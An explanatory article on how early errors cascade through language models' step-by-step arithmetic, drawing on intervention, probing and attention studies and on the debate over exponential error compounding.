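# Error cascades in step-by-step computation by language models

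## What an error cascade is

An error cascade in a language model's step-by-step computation is a chain of wrong values or new errors that follows from one early error. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it is the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a user asks a chatbot to calculate something, such as the cost of an order with a discount and tax, the model usually writes out a series of smaller calculations, each using results from earlier lines. An *intermediate value* is a result that the model writes partway through and uses later. If an early intermediate value is wrong, the model may do every later calculation correctly and still reach a wrong answer. It may also correct the mistake, or make new ones that it would otherwise have avoided.

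### How a model calculates in steps

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text: a word, part of a word, a digit or a few digits. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes this procedure as a product of probabilities. For an answer of three tokens to a prompt X, the product is

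Q(y₁, y₂, y₃ | X) = Q(y₁ | X) × Q(y₂ | y₁, X) × Q(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X).

When a language model is in use, it predicts each token from the ones it has already produced, right or wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) stress in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this differs from basic training, where the model predicts each token from the true text up to that point.

A model's *context* is all the text it can read when it produces the next token. It consists of the user's question and everything the model has written so far. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that uses an operation called *attention* to draw information from earlier tokens. If a calculation needs a 36 from two lines above, the model uses attention to retrieve it. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) compares this arrangement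 to a read–write memory, in which the model writes its state as text and reads it back.

A model's *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. One run of the network passes through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot fit a long series of operations that depend on each other. To go further, the model has to write a token and feed it into the next run. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on small transformers that had to multiply long sequences of elements of a finite group (a set with its own multiplication rule, such as certain rearrangements of five objects). Models that wrote down the running product after each element solved every length tested, up to 128 elements. Erasing the running products reduced accuracy to chance. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing the chain of thought lowered the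 accuracy of openly available models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Because later steps depend on what the model wrote in earlier ones, an error in an early step can spread to the steps after it.

Ordinary generation never removes a token. As Diab (2026) writes in *Reviser*, "a mistake can only be followed by more text". A model can write "wait, that should be 36" and continue from 36, but the wrong number stays in the context, where the model can still attend to it. Diab built a small experimental model that writes with a cursor and has a delete action. It removed an accidental repetition of the last token about 86% of the time but rarely caught plausible wrong words. This suggests that such a model may also do poorly on arithmetic errors, since a wrong number usually looks as plausible as the right one.

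Text diffusion models are another exception. They refine a whole block of tokens over many passes and can change any of them. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked one such model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. The model first favoured 9, then changed it to 8 after the reasoning further down had formed. In other trials, the model settled on a wrong answer early and did not correct it. Most frontier systems still generate text strictly from left to right, and the rest of the discussion concerns them.

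### A small example

Suppose a model has to multiply 12 by 3, add 15 and double the result. In the first step it writes 38 instead of 36.

| Step | Correct value | Value the model writes | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 | 36 | 38 | local error |
| add 15 | 51 | 53 | propagated error |
| double | 102 | 106 | propagated error |

A *local error* is a step in which the model computes a wrong value from correct inputs. A *propagated error* is a wrong value that the model computed correctly from a wrong input. The distinction follows *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which represents each calculation as a graph, with an arrow from every value to the values that depend on it, and compares the model's graph with the correct one. In the table, 53 is a propagated error because the model added correctly but used a wrong input. A grader who looks only at the final answer,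 106, cannot tell whether the model made one local error or three.

*Recovery* is a return to correct values after an error. It can be deliberate, as when a model rereads the question and corrects itself. It can also be accidental, as when a model already using a wrong value writes "38 + 15 = 51" and this second mistake restores the correct value. Dziri and colleagues call the accidental case a restoration error and suspect that it often results from memorised answers. To study how a model handles a wrong number, experimenters usually plant one, called an *injected error*. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which a total of 8 apples is changed to 12. The model may carry on with 12, point out that the problem gives a different number, or continue with 8 without mentioning the change.

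Real traces are messier than the table. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li et al., 2026), a survey of reasoning errors, works through a solution in which a model gave the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1. The model then introduced three more wrong remainders and used them in later products. Correcting only the last line would leave the errors in the derivation.

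How an error changes during a calculation depends on the operations that follow it. In the example, the first value is too high by 2. Adding 15 leaves the error unchanged, so 53 is also too high by 2. Doubling increases the error to 4. In general, if a step multiplies its input by *a* and adds *b*, an error of size *e* becomes *a* × *e*, whatever the value of *b*. Ten doublings in a row would turn the error of 2 into 2,048, while repeated halving would shrink it towards zero. Dziri and colleagues make the same point about longer calculations that apply one rule repeatedly, where errors can grow without limit if the multiplier is one or more.

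Rounding and comparison can remove an error. For example, totals of 106 and 102 both round to 100 at the nearest hundred, and both exceed 100. Whether the error disappears depends on where the boundary happens to lie. Rounding to the nearest ten gives 110 and 100, which widens the gap from 4 to 10, and only 106 exceeds 105. Dziri and colleagues use the term "collision" for two different inputs that lead to the same output. Long multiplication has few collisions, so a wrong digit in it seldom disappears by itself.

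### Two ways a cascade grows

In the table, the model makes one mistake, writing 38 instead of 36, and carries out every later step correctly. In this kind of cascade, later values are wrong only because they depend on the first wrong value, so the cascade's size depends on how many of them use it. If someone corrects the 38 and the model recomputes the lines below, the later errors disappear.

Such cascades seem to be common. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied competition mathematics solutions written by a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used a stronger model, with human checks, to mark the invalid passages. Of the failed solutions, 43.5% contained exactly one invalid passage. More than 85% of the points where reasoning went wrong were in the first 30% of the text, and what followed was mostly coherent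 reasoning on a false basis. These figures come from one small model, and larger models may well fail differently.

A wrong value can also make the model more likely to make new mistakes in later steps. Suppose the model wrongly writes 38, then writes "38 + 15 = 54". The 54 is a new error, because 38 plus 15 is 53. If the earlier error made this one more likely, it extended the cascade by lowering the model's *step accuracy*, the probability that the model carries out one step correctly from whatever state it starts in.

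Multiplication is a clean test of this effect because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. In 47 × 86, the last digit is 2 because 7 × 6 = 42, whatever the other digits of the answer are. Errors in those other digits should therefore not affect a model's accuracy on the last one. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that the models tested got the last digit right more often, and with more confidence, after correct digits than after wrong ones. Having wrong digits in the context was associated with worse arithmetic even though the last digit is not calculated from them.

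*Self-conditioning* is the rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own earlier errors. A related effect in prose is the *snowballed hallucination*, a false claim that a model makes to fit an earlier error but identifies as false when asked about it separately.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough formula for such an effect. Let *q* be the chance of failure at a step when every earlier step is correct, and let each earlier failure add a fixed amount *c* to the chance of failure at every later step. The chance of failure at step *t* is then roughly *q* × (1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹. With *q* at 1% and *c* at 0.02, it rises from 1% at the first step to about 7% at the hundredth. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit *c* to any data. Real models may not respond to their errors so regularly.

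When a solution contains two mistakes, the first may have caused the second, or the problem may be hard enough to make both likely. To separate these explanations, experimenters have to keep the problem fixed and change only whether the context contains the first error. This is the main use of injected errors.

### The simplest model of compounding

If a model carries out each step of a calculation correctly with probability *p*, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. Small improvements in *p* therefore have a large effect on long calculations. With a step accuracy of 99%, all 100 steps of a calculation succeed about 37% of the time, and with 99.9% they succeed about 90% of the time. The same relationship can be expressed as a *horizon length*, the number of steps a model can complete without error at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon length is 68 steps at an accuracy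 of 99% and 692 at 99.9%.

Critics of language models have used this rule to argue that long outputs must fail. Their argument depends on two assumptions, both open to doubt.

The rule assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step of every problem. Suppose a model never errs on half of its problems and has a step accuracy of 98% on the other half. Its average step accuracy is still 99%, but it completes 100 steps without error about 57% of the time, more often than the rule predicts, because all its errors fall in the harder half. Self-conditioning also violates independence. It begins only after the first error, so it does not change the chance of an error-free run, but it lowers any average of step accuracy over runs that already contain errors. With that average, the rule predicts too few error-free runs.

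Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only some 5% to 10% of tokens carry the decisions on which the rest depend, so a calculation that treats every token alike overestimates the risk of failure. Their evidence comes from several separate lines of research, and nobody had measured all the quantities in their formula on one task. For arithmetic, it is more useful to count steps than tokens, because nearly all the risk of error is in the digits of a sum rather than the words around it.

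*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) provides direct evidence against the formula. Raju and Netrapalli ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. One of their eight tasks was a long chain of multiplications and additions, like the small example above. The independent-error rule fitted the results poorly. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short tasks, then dropped as the tasks got longer. They attribute this pattern to small errors in attention that build up over the context until they cross a threshold. Their own formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one, so the independent-error rule has no settled replacement.

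The other assumption is that the model never recovers from an error. If it can recover, *pⁿ* is still the chance of a flawless run, but no longer the chance of a correct final answer. In Dziri and colleagues' analysis, a model at a correct value goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and a model at a wrong value returns to the correct one with probability *c*. Over a long calculation, the chance of being at the correct value settles at *c* / (*c* + *e*). With *e* at 1% and *c* at 5%, that is about 83%, compared with 37% for a flawless run of 100 steps. Dziri and colleagues expected *c* to be tiny because they had in mind a model that returns to the right value only by chance. Deliberate checking can raise *c*, and Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a procedure that verifies each step and backtracks could in principle keep errors from compounding at all.

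Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make errors and more chances to correct them, as Yu and colleagues also observe. The net effect depends on how often the extra steps do each, so length alone is a poor guide to it. Among the solutions that Zhu and colleagues examined, the failed ones were much longer than the correct ones, and most of the extra text came after the first invalid passage, as the model kept building on it. When the researchers restarted the model several times from the last valid passage, at least one new attempt reached the right answer in more than 20% of the failed cases. These attempts had an advantage over a model in the middle of a calculation, because the error was no longer in the context.

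## How later steps read a changed carry digit

If a model calculates new values from the ones it has already written, replacing one written value should change everything that depends on it. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen-2.5-1.5B, an openly available model with 1.5 billion parameters, to write out every step when doing long multiplication or finding the best path through a grid of numbers. They then changed one number in the model's working, deleted everything after that number and let the model continue.

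The replacement was random but plausible, with as many digits as the original and, in longer numbers, the same first digit. The researchers also worked out what a computer program would output if someone overwrote that one variable and ran the remaining steps as usual. An intervention counted as a success if the model's output matched the program's.

### Following one carry

In one example, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7, working from right to left. For each digit, it wrote the product of that digit and 7, the digit to keep and the carry. After 3 × 7 = 21, it correctly wrote digit 1 and carry 2. The researchers changed the carry to 4.

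| Step | Original calculation | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 | 21: digit 1, carry 2 | 21: digit 1, carry **4** |
| 9 × 7 + carry | 63 + 2 = 65: digit 5, carry 6 | 63 + 4 = 67: digit **7**, carry 6 |
| 4 × 7 + carry | 28 + 6 = 34: digit 4, carry 3 | unchanged |
| 8 × 7 + carry | 56 + 3 = 59: digit 9, carry 5 | unchanged |
| Product | 59451 | 594**7**1 |

The model wrote 59471, as the program would. In this format, the working includes 63 and the resulting digit and carry, but not the intermediate sum, 65 or 67. The model therefore had to read the carry from the line above, add it to 63 inside the network and write only the result.

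Here the error stayed in one digit because 65 and 67 both leave a carry of 6. Changing the carry to 7 would have affected more digits, because 63 + 7 is 70, which leaves a carry of 7 and makes the product 59501. In a full problem such as 8493 × 8877, the product 59471 would make the final answer too high by 20.

The equation 3 × 7 = 21 came right before the altered carry, so the context contained everything needed to spot the change. But the model had been trained on worked solutions in a fixed format that had no place for corrections. Its behaviour shows that it read the carry, but gives little evidence about whether a general-purpose model would point out an altered one. Experimenters have tested that by planting errors in larger models.

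### How often the changed value took effect

When the task was multiplying two four-digit numbers, 7,383 of 9,999 interventions (74%) succeeded. The success rate on the grid task was considerably higher, but the paper gives it only in a chart.

In the grid task, the model has to find the largest possible sum along a path from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. For each cell, it writes the best total so far, which is the cell's number plus the larger of the totals above it and to its left. In one grid, a cell containing 61 has a total of 20 above it and 56 to its left, so its total is 56 + 61 = 117. Changing the 20 to 25 would not affect the 117. If the best path avoids an altered cell, a model that ignores the change gives the same final answer as one that uses it. To the extent that the scoring relied on final answers, this could have raised the success rate.

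Zhu, Wang and Sui sorted the 2,616 failures on multiplication into five groups:

| Cause of failure | What the model did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | wrote an easy partial product directly, without using its digits | 1,291 |
| Addition | added up the partial products wrongly | 767 |
| Reconstruction | wrote a partial product that conflicted with its digits | 496 |
| Copying | carried a partial product wrongly into the final sum | 6 |
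| Other | various | 56 |

The addition errors are surprising because the same model was almost perfect on unaltered problems. The altered number may have made new mistakes more likely. The model may also have gone back to the original number in some cases, because some interventions changed a number in the final sum itself, where it conflicted with a partial product a few lines above. Using the earlier number would also produce a mismatch with the program. The counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

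### When the model takes a shortcut

Shortcuts caused almost half of the failures, usually when one of the factors was 0 or 1. In one case, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed as it should have, so the model read the altered carry, but it then wrote the same product as before. Any number multiplied by 1 is itself, and the model had apparently learned to copy 7967 from the question instead of assembling the product from its digits.

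If the altered carry was the first one, the digits from right to left would be 7, 5, 0 and 8, which gives 8,057 instead of 7,967. A program that followed the written method would then use 8,057,000 in the final sum, but the model used 7,967,000. A computation graph would show the product depending on the digits, but here the model did not compute the product from them.

The experiment counts this as a failure, even though the shortcut kept the wrong carry out of the final sum without the model pointing out or correcting it. A shortcut also makes the working a poor guide to how the model got its result. The working could include a wrong digit that had no effect, or correct digits that the model didn't use to get the product.

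### Numbers and the words around them

The written values mattered much more than the wording. Without a chain of thought, the model began to struggle when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. Zhu, Wang and Sui also trained it on a shortened chain of thought that left out words such as "Calculate", "digit" and "carry", so a line like "7*8=56, digit 8, carry 5" became "7*8 8 5". Accuracy was about the same as with the full wording, and sometimes slightly better.

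They also replaced each digit and carry with one special token that held both in a list of 20 numbers. Accuracy barely changed on multiplication but fell by 9% on one size of grid, where each token had to hold a larger number. In all these tests, the researchers trained the model on the new format first, so the results show that a model can learn to work without the words. A model that normally writes full sentences may still depend on them, for example to tell which number is the carry.

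The researchers used probes to find where in the network the next value appears. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a particular value from the network's internal activity at one layer. On the grid task, they probed the token just before each new value. The probes never recovered the complete value in the early layers, but their accuracy rose quickly around layer 20 of 28. This fits earlier findings that the first layers gather information from previous tokens and the later layers determine the output.

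The model could also do only a limited amount of calculation between two written values. When the researchers merged neighbouring grid values, so that one step required up to three times as many operations, the probes still recovered one- and two-digit values but almost never larger ones. Skipping intermediate values can therefore cause local errors, even though it leaves fewer written numbers that could be wrong.

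A successful probe does not prove that the model uses what the probe finds. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) studied word problems with the answer *a* + *b* − *c*, in which the model never writes *a* + *b* but a trace of that sum is faintly readable inside the network. Altering the internal trace of the final answer changed the digit the model wrote in 91% of the pairs tested, but altering the trace of *a* + *b* did so in only about 4%. Written steps are easier to test, because experimenters can change the text directly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), which looks for hidden carries in a small multiplication model, left out the chain of thought because, although the model reached 100% accuracy with it, the calculation was then in the text and there was nothing left to find inside the network.

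### How information travels between steps

Each layer of a transformer has several attention *heads*, each with its own way of selecting earlier tokens to draw on. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on that reasoning model's output, for heads that link a model's reasoning to its final answer. As the models wrote their answers, the attention of certain heads in the middle layers moved along the reasoning text from the beginning, often stopping near words such as "wait" or "alternatively".

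Strong attention to a passage can be misleading, so the researchers also intervened directly. They gave a model pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. They then copied the internal activity at the answer in one question's chain of thought into the run for the other question. In the main example, this moved the model's preference up to about halfway from one answer to the other. The effect of the copied activity faded in the later layers, and activity at the end of the answer began to matter at about the same depth. This suggests that the middle layers carry the value from the first position to the second. Because the intervention changed all the activity at a token, it does not show which attention heads carried the value.

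Zhang and colleagues also used one of these heads to trace an error. A model had to simplify 4(3*r*³ + 5*r* − 6) − 6(2*r*³ − *r*² + 4*r*) and write the result in the form A*r*² + B*r* + C. The correct answer is 6*r*² − 4*r* − 24, but the model wrote that C is 0. At that point, the head focused on an earlier remark that 0*r*³ is 0 and can be ignored. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model had confused the vanished *r*³ term with the constant. But the model had already written the simplified expression as 6*r*² − 4*r*, without the −24, and C is 0 in that expression. A simpler explanation may be that the statement about C is a propagated error and the local error came earlier.

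Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used a different method to find which sentences depend on earlier ones. They blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. A large change suggests that the later sentence draws directly on the blocked one. They applied this method to 20 solutions by a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters.

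In one solution, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The model then converted the number to decimal, 419,430, and calculated that this needs 19 binary digits. It found that this conflicted with 20, checked its arithmetic and explained that leading zeros do not count.

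Blocking attention showed that the sentence noting the conflict depended on a sentence about the first answer, 31 sentences earlier, and that the final explanation depended on it too. The model was still reading its wrong value, but it compared that value with a second result, whereas in the carry experiment it used the wrong value in its calculation. Whether a wrong number causes further errors therefore depends partly on how the later step uses it.

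This is one example, and Bogdan and colleagues did not study error correction systematically. Blocking a sentence also puts the model in a situation that was not in its training. As a check, they compared the results with those of a method that regenerates the solution from a given sentence. The two sets of results agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

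### When right and wrong answers compete

A model sometimes writes a wrong value even though its network also contains a signal for the right one. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with at most about 8 billion parameters on seven tasks, including long multiplication. They compared cases where a model wrote the correct token with cases where it made a mistake at the same kind of step.

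A detailed analysis of Qwen2.5-7B used a task that requires keeping track of a long series of actions. The attention heads that wrote the answer, mostly in the later layers, were largely the same for right and wrong predictions, with six of the top ten overlapping. In two of these heads, the correct token was still among the leading candidates when the model made a mistake, with an average rank of 4.3, against 2.5 for the wrong token. The heads that processed the input earlier in the network were almost completely different for right and wrong predictions, apart from a few basic heads that every prediction needed.

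Switching off one of the heads behind the wrong predictions often restored the right token. For each of the four most effective heads, this raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. Li and colleagues then built a system that switches off such heads whenever the model's predictions seem uncertain. On multiplication, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 43.0% to 48.2%. When the researchers gave the system the exact locations of the errors, accuracy reached 58.3%. Llama-3-8B stayed at 0% on multiplication in both cases, so competition between heads cannot fully explain its failures.

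### Producing a wrong sign

In the carry experiment, the researchers supplied the wrong value and the model only had to read it. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied how models produce a wrong value themselves, using solutions in which a model wrote a number with the right size but the wrong sign.

In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B had to find the determinant of a 4-by-4 table of numbers, a single number that can be calculated by adding and subtracting four terms with alternating signs. The correct calculation was 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83. The model put a minus where the third term needed a plus, and because that term was itself negative, −120 became +120. It then correctly calculated 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323, so the sign, its only local error, raised the answer by 240.

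Agarwal and colleagues replayed such solutions in five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. At the token just before the wrong sign, they converted the network's state after each layer into scores for plus and minus. The wrong sign's lead over the correct one was largest in the last quarter of the network in 72% to 97% of the determinant errors with a clear reading, depending on the model. On a calculus task, the range was 70% to 100%. Correct signs mostly appeared just as late, so a sign's late appearance does not indicate an error.

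They argue that an error inherited from earlier in the calculation would have shown up in the middle layers, where they saw almost nothing. Only 26 of 703 determinant errors had a real early lead. One weakness of this argument is that the method reads every layer as if it were the last, so it may miss information that the middle layers hold in another form.

The signal for the wrong sign came mainly from feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers and process each token position separately. In every case with a clear reading, the wrong sign's final lead was at least 2 points. Switching off a single attention head lowered that lead by at most 0.46 points, so no single head accounted for the wrong sign in these tests. Agarwal and colleagues did not run the tests on Qwen, and on Llama they tested only one group of determinant errors.

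Most feed-forward layers could also be removed individually with little effect, because several of them pushed towards the same sign. In some models, removing five together sharply reduced that sign's lead. These layers also carried no separate signal for mistakes. Removing the internal signal for "minus" from Llama-3.3-70B corrected some wrong minus signs but also reversed 131 of 138 correct ones in the determinant problems.

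This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that switching off one head often corrects an error. The two groups studied different models and tasks, and they may also have examined different layers. The four most effective heads in Li and colleagues' analysis were in the first and fourteenth layers, whereas Agarwal and colleagues measured individual heads' contributions only in the last 13 layers. An early head could influence which sign the later layers write without carrying the sign itself.

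A model can produce a wrong value and then read it later in the same solution. Late layers write the wrong sign, and later steps use it much as the small Qwen model used its altered carry. Correcting the sign in the text would not change the layers that wrote it, so they could make the same mistake again.

### How far the results generalise

The 74% success rate comes from one small model trained on tens of thousands of multiplications in a single rigid format. Zhu, Wang and Sui chose artificial tasks because intermediate values are hard to identify in ordinary word problems. Their experiment shows that a language model can treat a written number as an input even when the previous line contradicts it, but it does not show how often other models do so.

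Studies of the network's interior are also limited because they require access to a model's parameters, which the developers of most frontier systems do not release. Agarwal and colleagues examined a model with 675 billion parameters and found that 39 of its 51 sign errors peaked late in the network, but they did not switch off parts of the model because that would have cost too much. Most of the other evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

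For comparison, Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested Olmo-3-7B, a model with general training and no special training in one format for sums. Dalton let it solve additions in its own words and then hid parts of the working. Hiding a line that used a carry, such as "2+4+1 (carry)", changed the corresponding digit of the answer about as often as hiding a random line. Hiding both that line and the one before it, where the model had worked out the carry, changed the digit significantly more often than hiding a random pair.

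The likely reason is that ordinary working often gives the same carry twice. If only one copy is changed, the model can still read the other, so changing a single number may have less effect than in the rigid format of Zhu, Wang and Sui. Hiding both lines only partly tests this explanation, because it also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing. Dalton also excluded unfinished solutions.

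Changing the carry inside the network was harder still. Probes could read the carry from Olmo's internal activity. But when Dalton replaced that activity with activity from a problem with the opposite carry, none of 64 attempts produced the complete answer the new carry required. A more flexible method that learned which part of the activity to swap succeeded in 12.5% of cases.

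## How errors build up in long multiplication

The carry experiment could not show how often models make mistakes on their own, or how those mistakes affect the rest of a calculation. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Faith and Fate*, in which Dziri and colleagues tested models from early 2023 on long multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem with lists of numbers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, solved 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers, and ChatGPT solved 55%. On larger problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. Those scores are now out of date, but researchers still argue about the paper's explanation for them.

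### A multiplication as a graph

In a *computation graph*, each value is a *node*, and arrows link it to the values that depend on it. The paper's example is 7 × 49, which long multiplication breaks into a few simple operations: multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit, taking the carry and joining the digits of the answer. The digits 7, 4 and 9 are the starting nodes. A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from a starting node, so 7 × 9 = 63 is in layer 1 and its carry, 6, is in layer 2. The product, 343, is in layer 5, so the graph's depth is 5.

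Suppose a model writes 7 × 9 = 56 and makes no other mistake.

| Layer | Node | Correct value | Model's value | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 9 | 63 | 56 | local error |
| 1 | 7 × 4 | 28 | 28 | fully correct |
| 2 | last digit of 7 × 9 | 3 | 6 | propagation error |
| 2 | carry from 7 × 9 | 6 | 5 | propagation error |
| 3 | 28 + carry | 34 | 33 | propagation error |
| 4 | last digit of the sum | 4 | 3 | propagation error |
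| 4 | carry from the sum | 3 | 3 | propagation error |
| 5 | product | 343 | 336 | propagation error |

Dziri and colleagues sort the nodes into four classes. A node is *fully correct* if its value, every value it depends on and all the computations behind them are correct. Local errors and propagated errors, which the paper calls *propagation errors*, are two more classes. In a *restoration error*, an incorrect computation produces the correct value for the node, as when the model writes 28 + 5 = 34 and the node's value should be 34.

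The classes don't fit every case well. The last carry in the table is correctly 3, but it counts as a propagation error because it comes from 33 instead of 34. A new mistake made on a wrong input, such as 28 + 5 = 32, fits none of the four classes. The classification is therefore of little use for testing whether one error makes the next more likely.

### What the 2023 models got wrong

Dziri and colleagues showed GPT-4 a few worked examples and fine-tuned GPT-3, an older model, on complete written solutions to problems of up to three by two digits. They then turned each model's working into a graph and compared it with the correct one. Almost all nodes near the start of the graph were fully correct, but the share fell sharply toward zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors.

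Fine-tuned GPT-3 was almost perfect on the problem sizes it was trained on and failed on larger ones. Training on about 1.8 million multiplications without written steps produced the same pattern, and training for much longer did not help.

Of the model's correct answers to four-by-two-digit problems, a size missing from the training, 82.3% had at least one error in the working. This percentage may be based on few cases, because the model rarely got problems of unfamiliar sizes right. The paper suggests that the model had memorised products, since ordinary text contains many multiplications with their results but few with all the steps. The small Qwen model in the carry experiment took a similar shortcut when it copied 7967 from the question.

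Like the last digit, the first digit of an answer is easy to get right without the full calculation. Knowing the factors' first digits removes about 79% of the uncertainty about it, whereas knowing their last digits removes only about 10% of the uncertainty about the tens digit. The models learned these patterns, so their wrong answers often had the correct first and last digits.

### Propagation or poor planning

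Dziri and colleagues concluded that models can perform single steps but "fail to plan and compose" them into a correct solution. Their error counts do not support the claim about planning. If a model follows the right plan but gets one early product wrong, most of the later steps are propagation errors, and the graph looks much like the ones in the paper. Steps that don't belong in the calculation, such as multiplying the wrong pair of digits, would be evidence of bad planning. But Dziri and colleagues count any value absent from the correct graph as wrong, which mixes misplanned steps with miscalculated ones. A better test would correct each local error as it appears and check whether the model then finishes the problem.

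Later papers contain clear cases where a model follows a good plan but gets one step wrong. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to multiply 62 by 79. It got both partial products right, 558 and 4340, but gave their sum as 4858 instead of 4898.

*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with only about 10.6 million parameters that also got the single-digit products right. Its training format required it to add as many as nine numbers at once, without writing a running total. The model was nearly perfect at adding two numbers but scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. Here the format caused the failure, because it required a step too large for a single run of the network.

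Raju and Netrapalli propose that noise in the attention mechanism, rather than an inability to combine steps, causes transformers' errors. In one test, they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the numbers as polynomials, multiply those and convert the result back. This put a label such as *x*³ next to each digit to mark its place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The polynomial method needed a longer plan, so its success suggests that finding the right digit had been a bigger problem than planning.

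### Repeated steps with a chance of recovery

*Faith and Fate* also contains a mathematical argument that long calculations must fail. One part covers separate subtasks, such as the partial products in a long multiplication. Suppose a model gets each of *n* partial products wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and then adds them perfectly. The total is right only if every partial product is right or the errors cancel out, and the probability of that approaches zero as *n* grows.

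Another part concerns a step that a model repeats many times, each time using the previous result. Multiplying a long number by 7 is an example, because each digit needs the carry from the one before. Let *sₙ* be the probability that the value after *n* steps is right. This can happen in two ways:

- The previous value was right and the model carries out the step correctly. The probability of this is (1 − *e*) × *sₙ₋₁*.
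- The previous value was wrong but the model returns to the right one. If the chance of recovery is at most *c*, the probability of this is at most *c* × (1 − *sₙ₋₁*).

Adding the two gives

*sₙ* ≤ (1 − *e* − *c*) × *sₙ₋₁* + *c*.

To find the long-run limit, replace both *sₙ* and *sₙ₋₁* with the same value *s* and treat the formula as an equation. Then (*c* + *e*) × *s* = *c*, so *s* = *c* / (*c* + *e*). Each step multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − *e* − *c*. For a calculation that starts from a correct value, this means

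*sₙ* ≤ *c* / (*c* + *e*) + (1 − *e* − *c*)ⁿ × *e* / (*c* + *e*).

If *c* is zero, the right-hand side is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is the *pⁿ* rule. The table shows the highest possible success rates when *e* is 0.01.

| Chance of recovery, *c* | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 39% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 83% | 83% |

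The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if *c* is much smaller than *e*. Dziri and colleagues expected *c* to be that small because recovering by accident takes a second mistake that happens to produce the one right value out of *N* possible ones. If all wrong results are about equally likely, *c* is roughly *e* / *N*, and the limit becomes 1 / (*N* + 1), or about 1% with 100 possible values. This limit doesn't depend on *e*, so a more accurate model would take longer to fall to the same level.

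This estimate is much too low for a model that checks its work, because such a model can correct a doubtful product by recalculating it from the question, not just by chance.

### LeCun's argument about all generated text

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied similar reasoning to all the text a language model produces by *autoregressive* generation, in which it predicts each token from the ones before it. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The formula appears in *Objective-Driven AI*, notes on a talk he gave in 2023. On a slide for a later talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". In posts that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he added that training can make *e* smaller but cannot eliminate the problem.

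In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the argument's algebra but questions its assumptions of a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery, which the *pⁿ* rule shares. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

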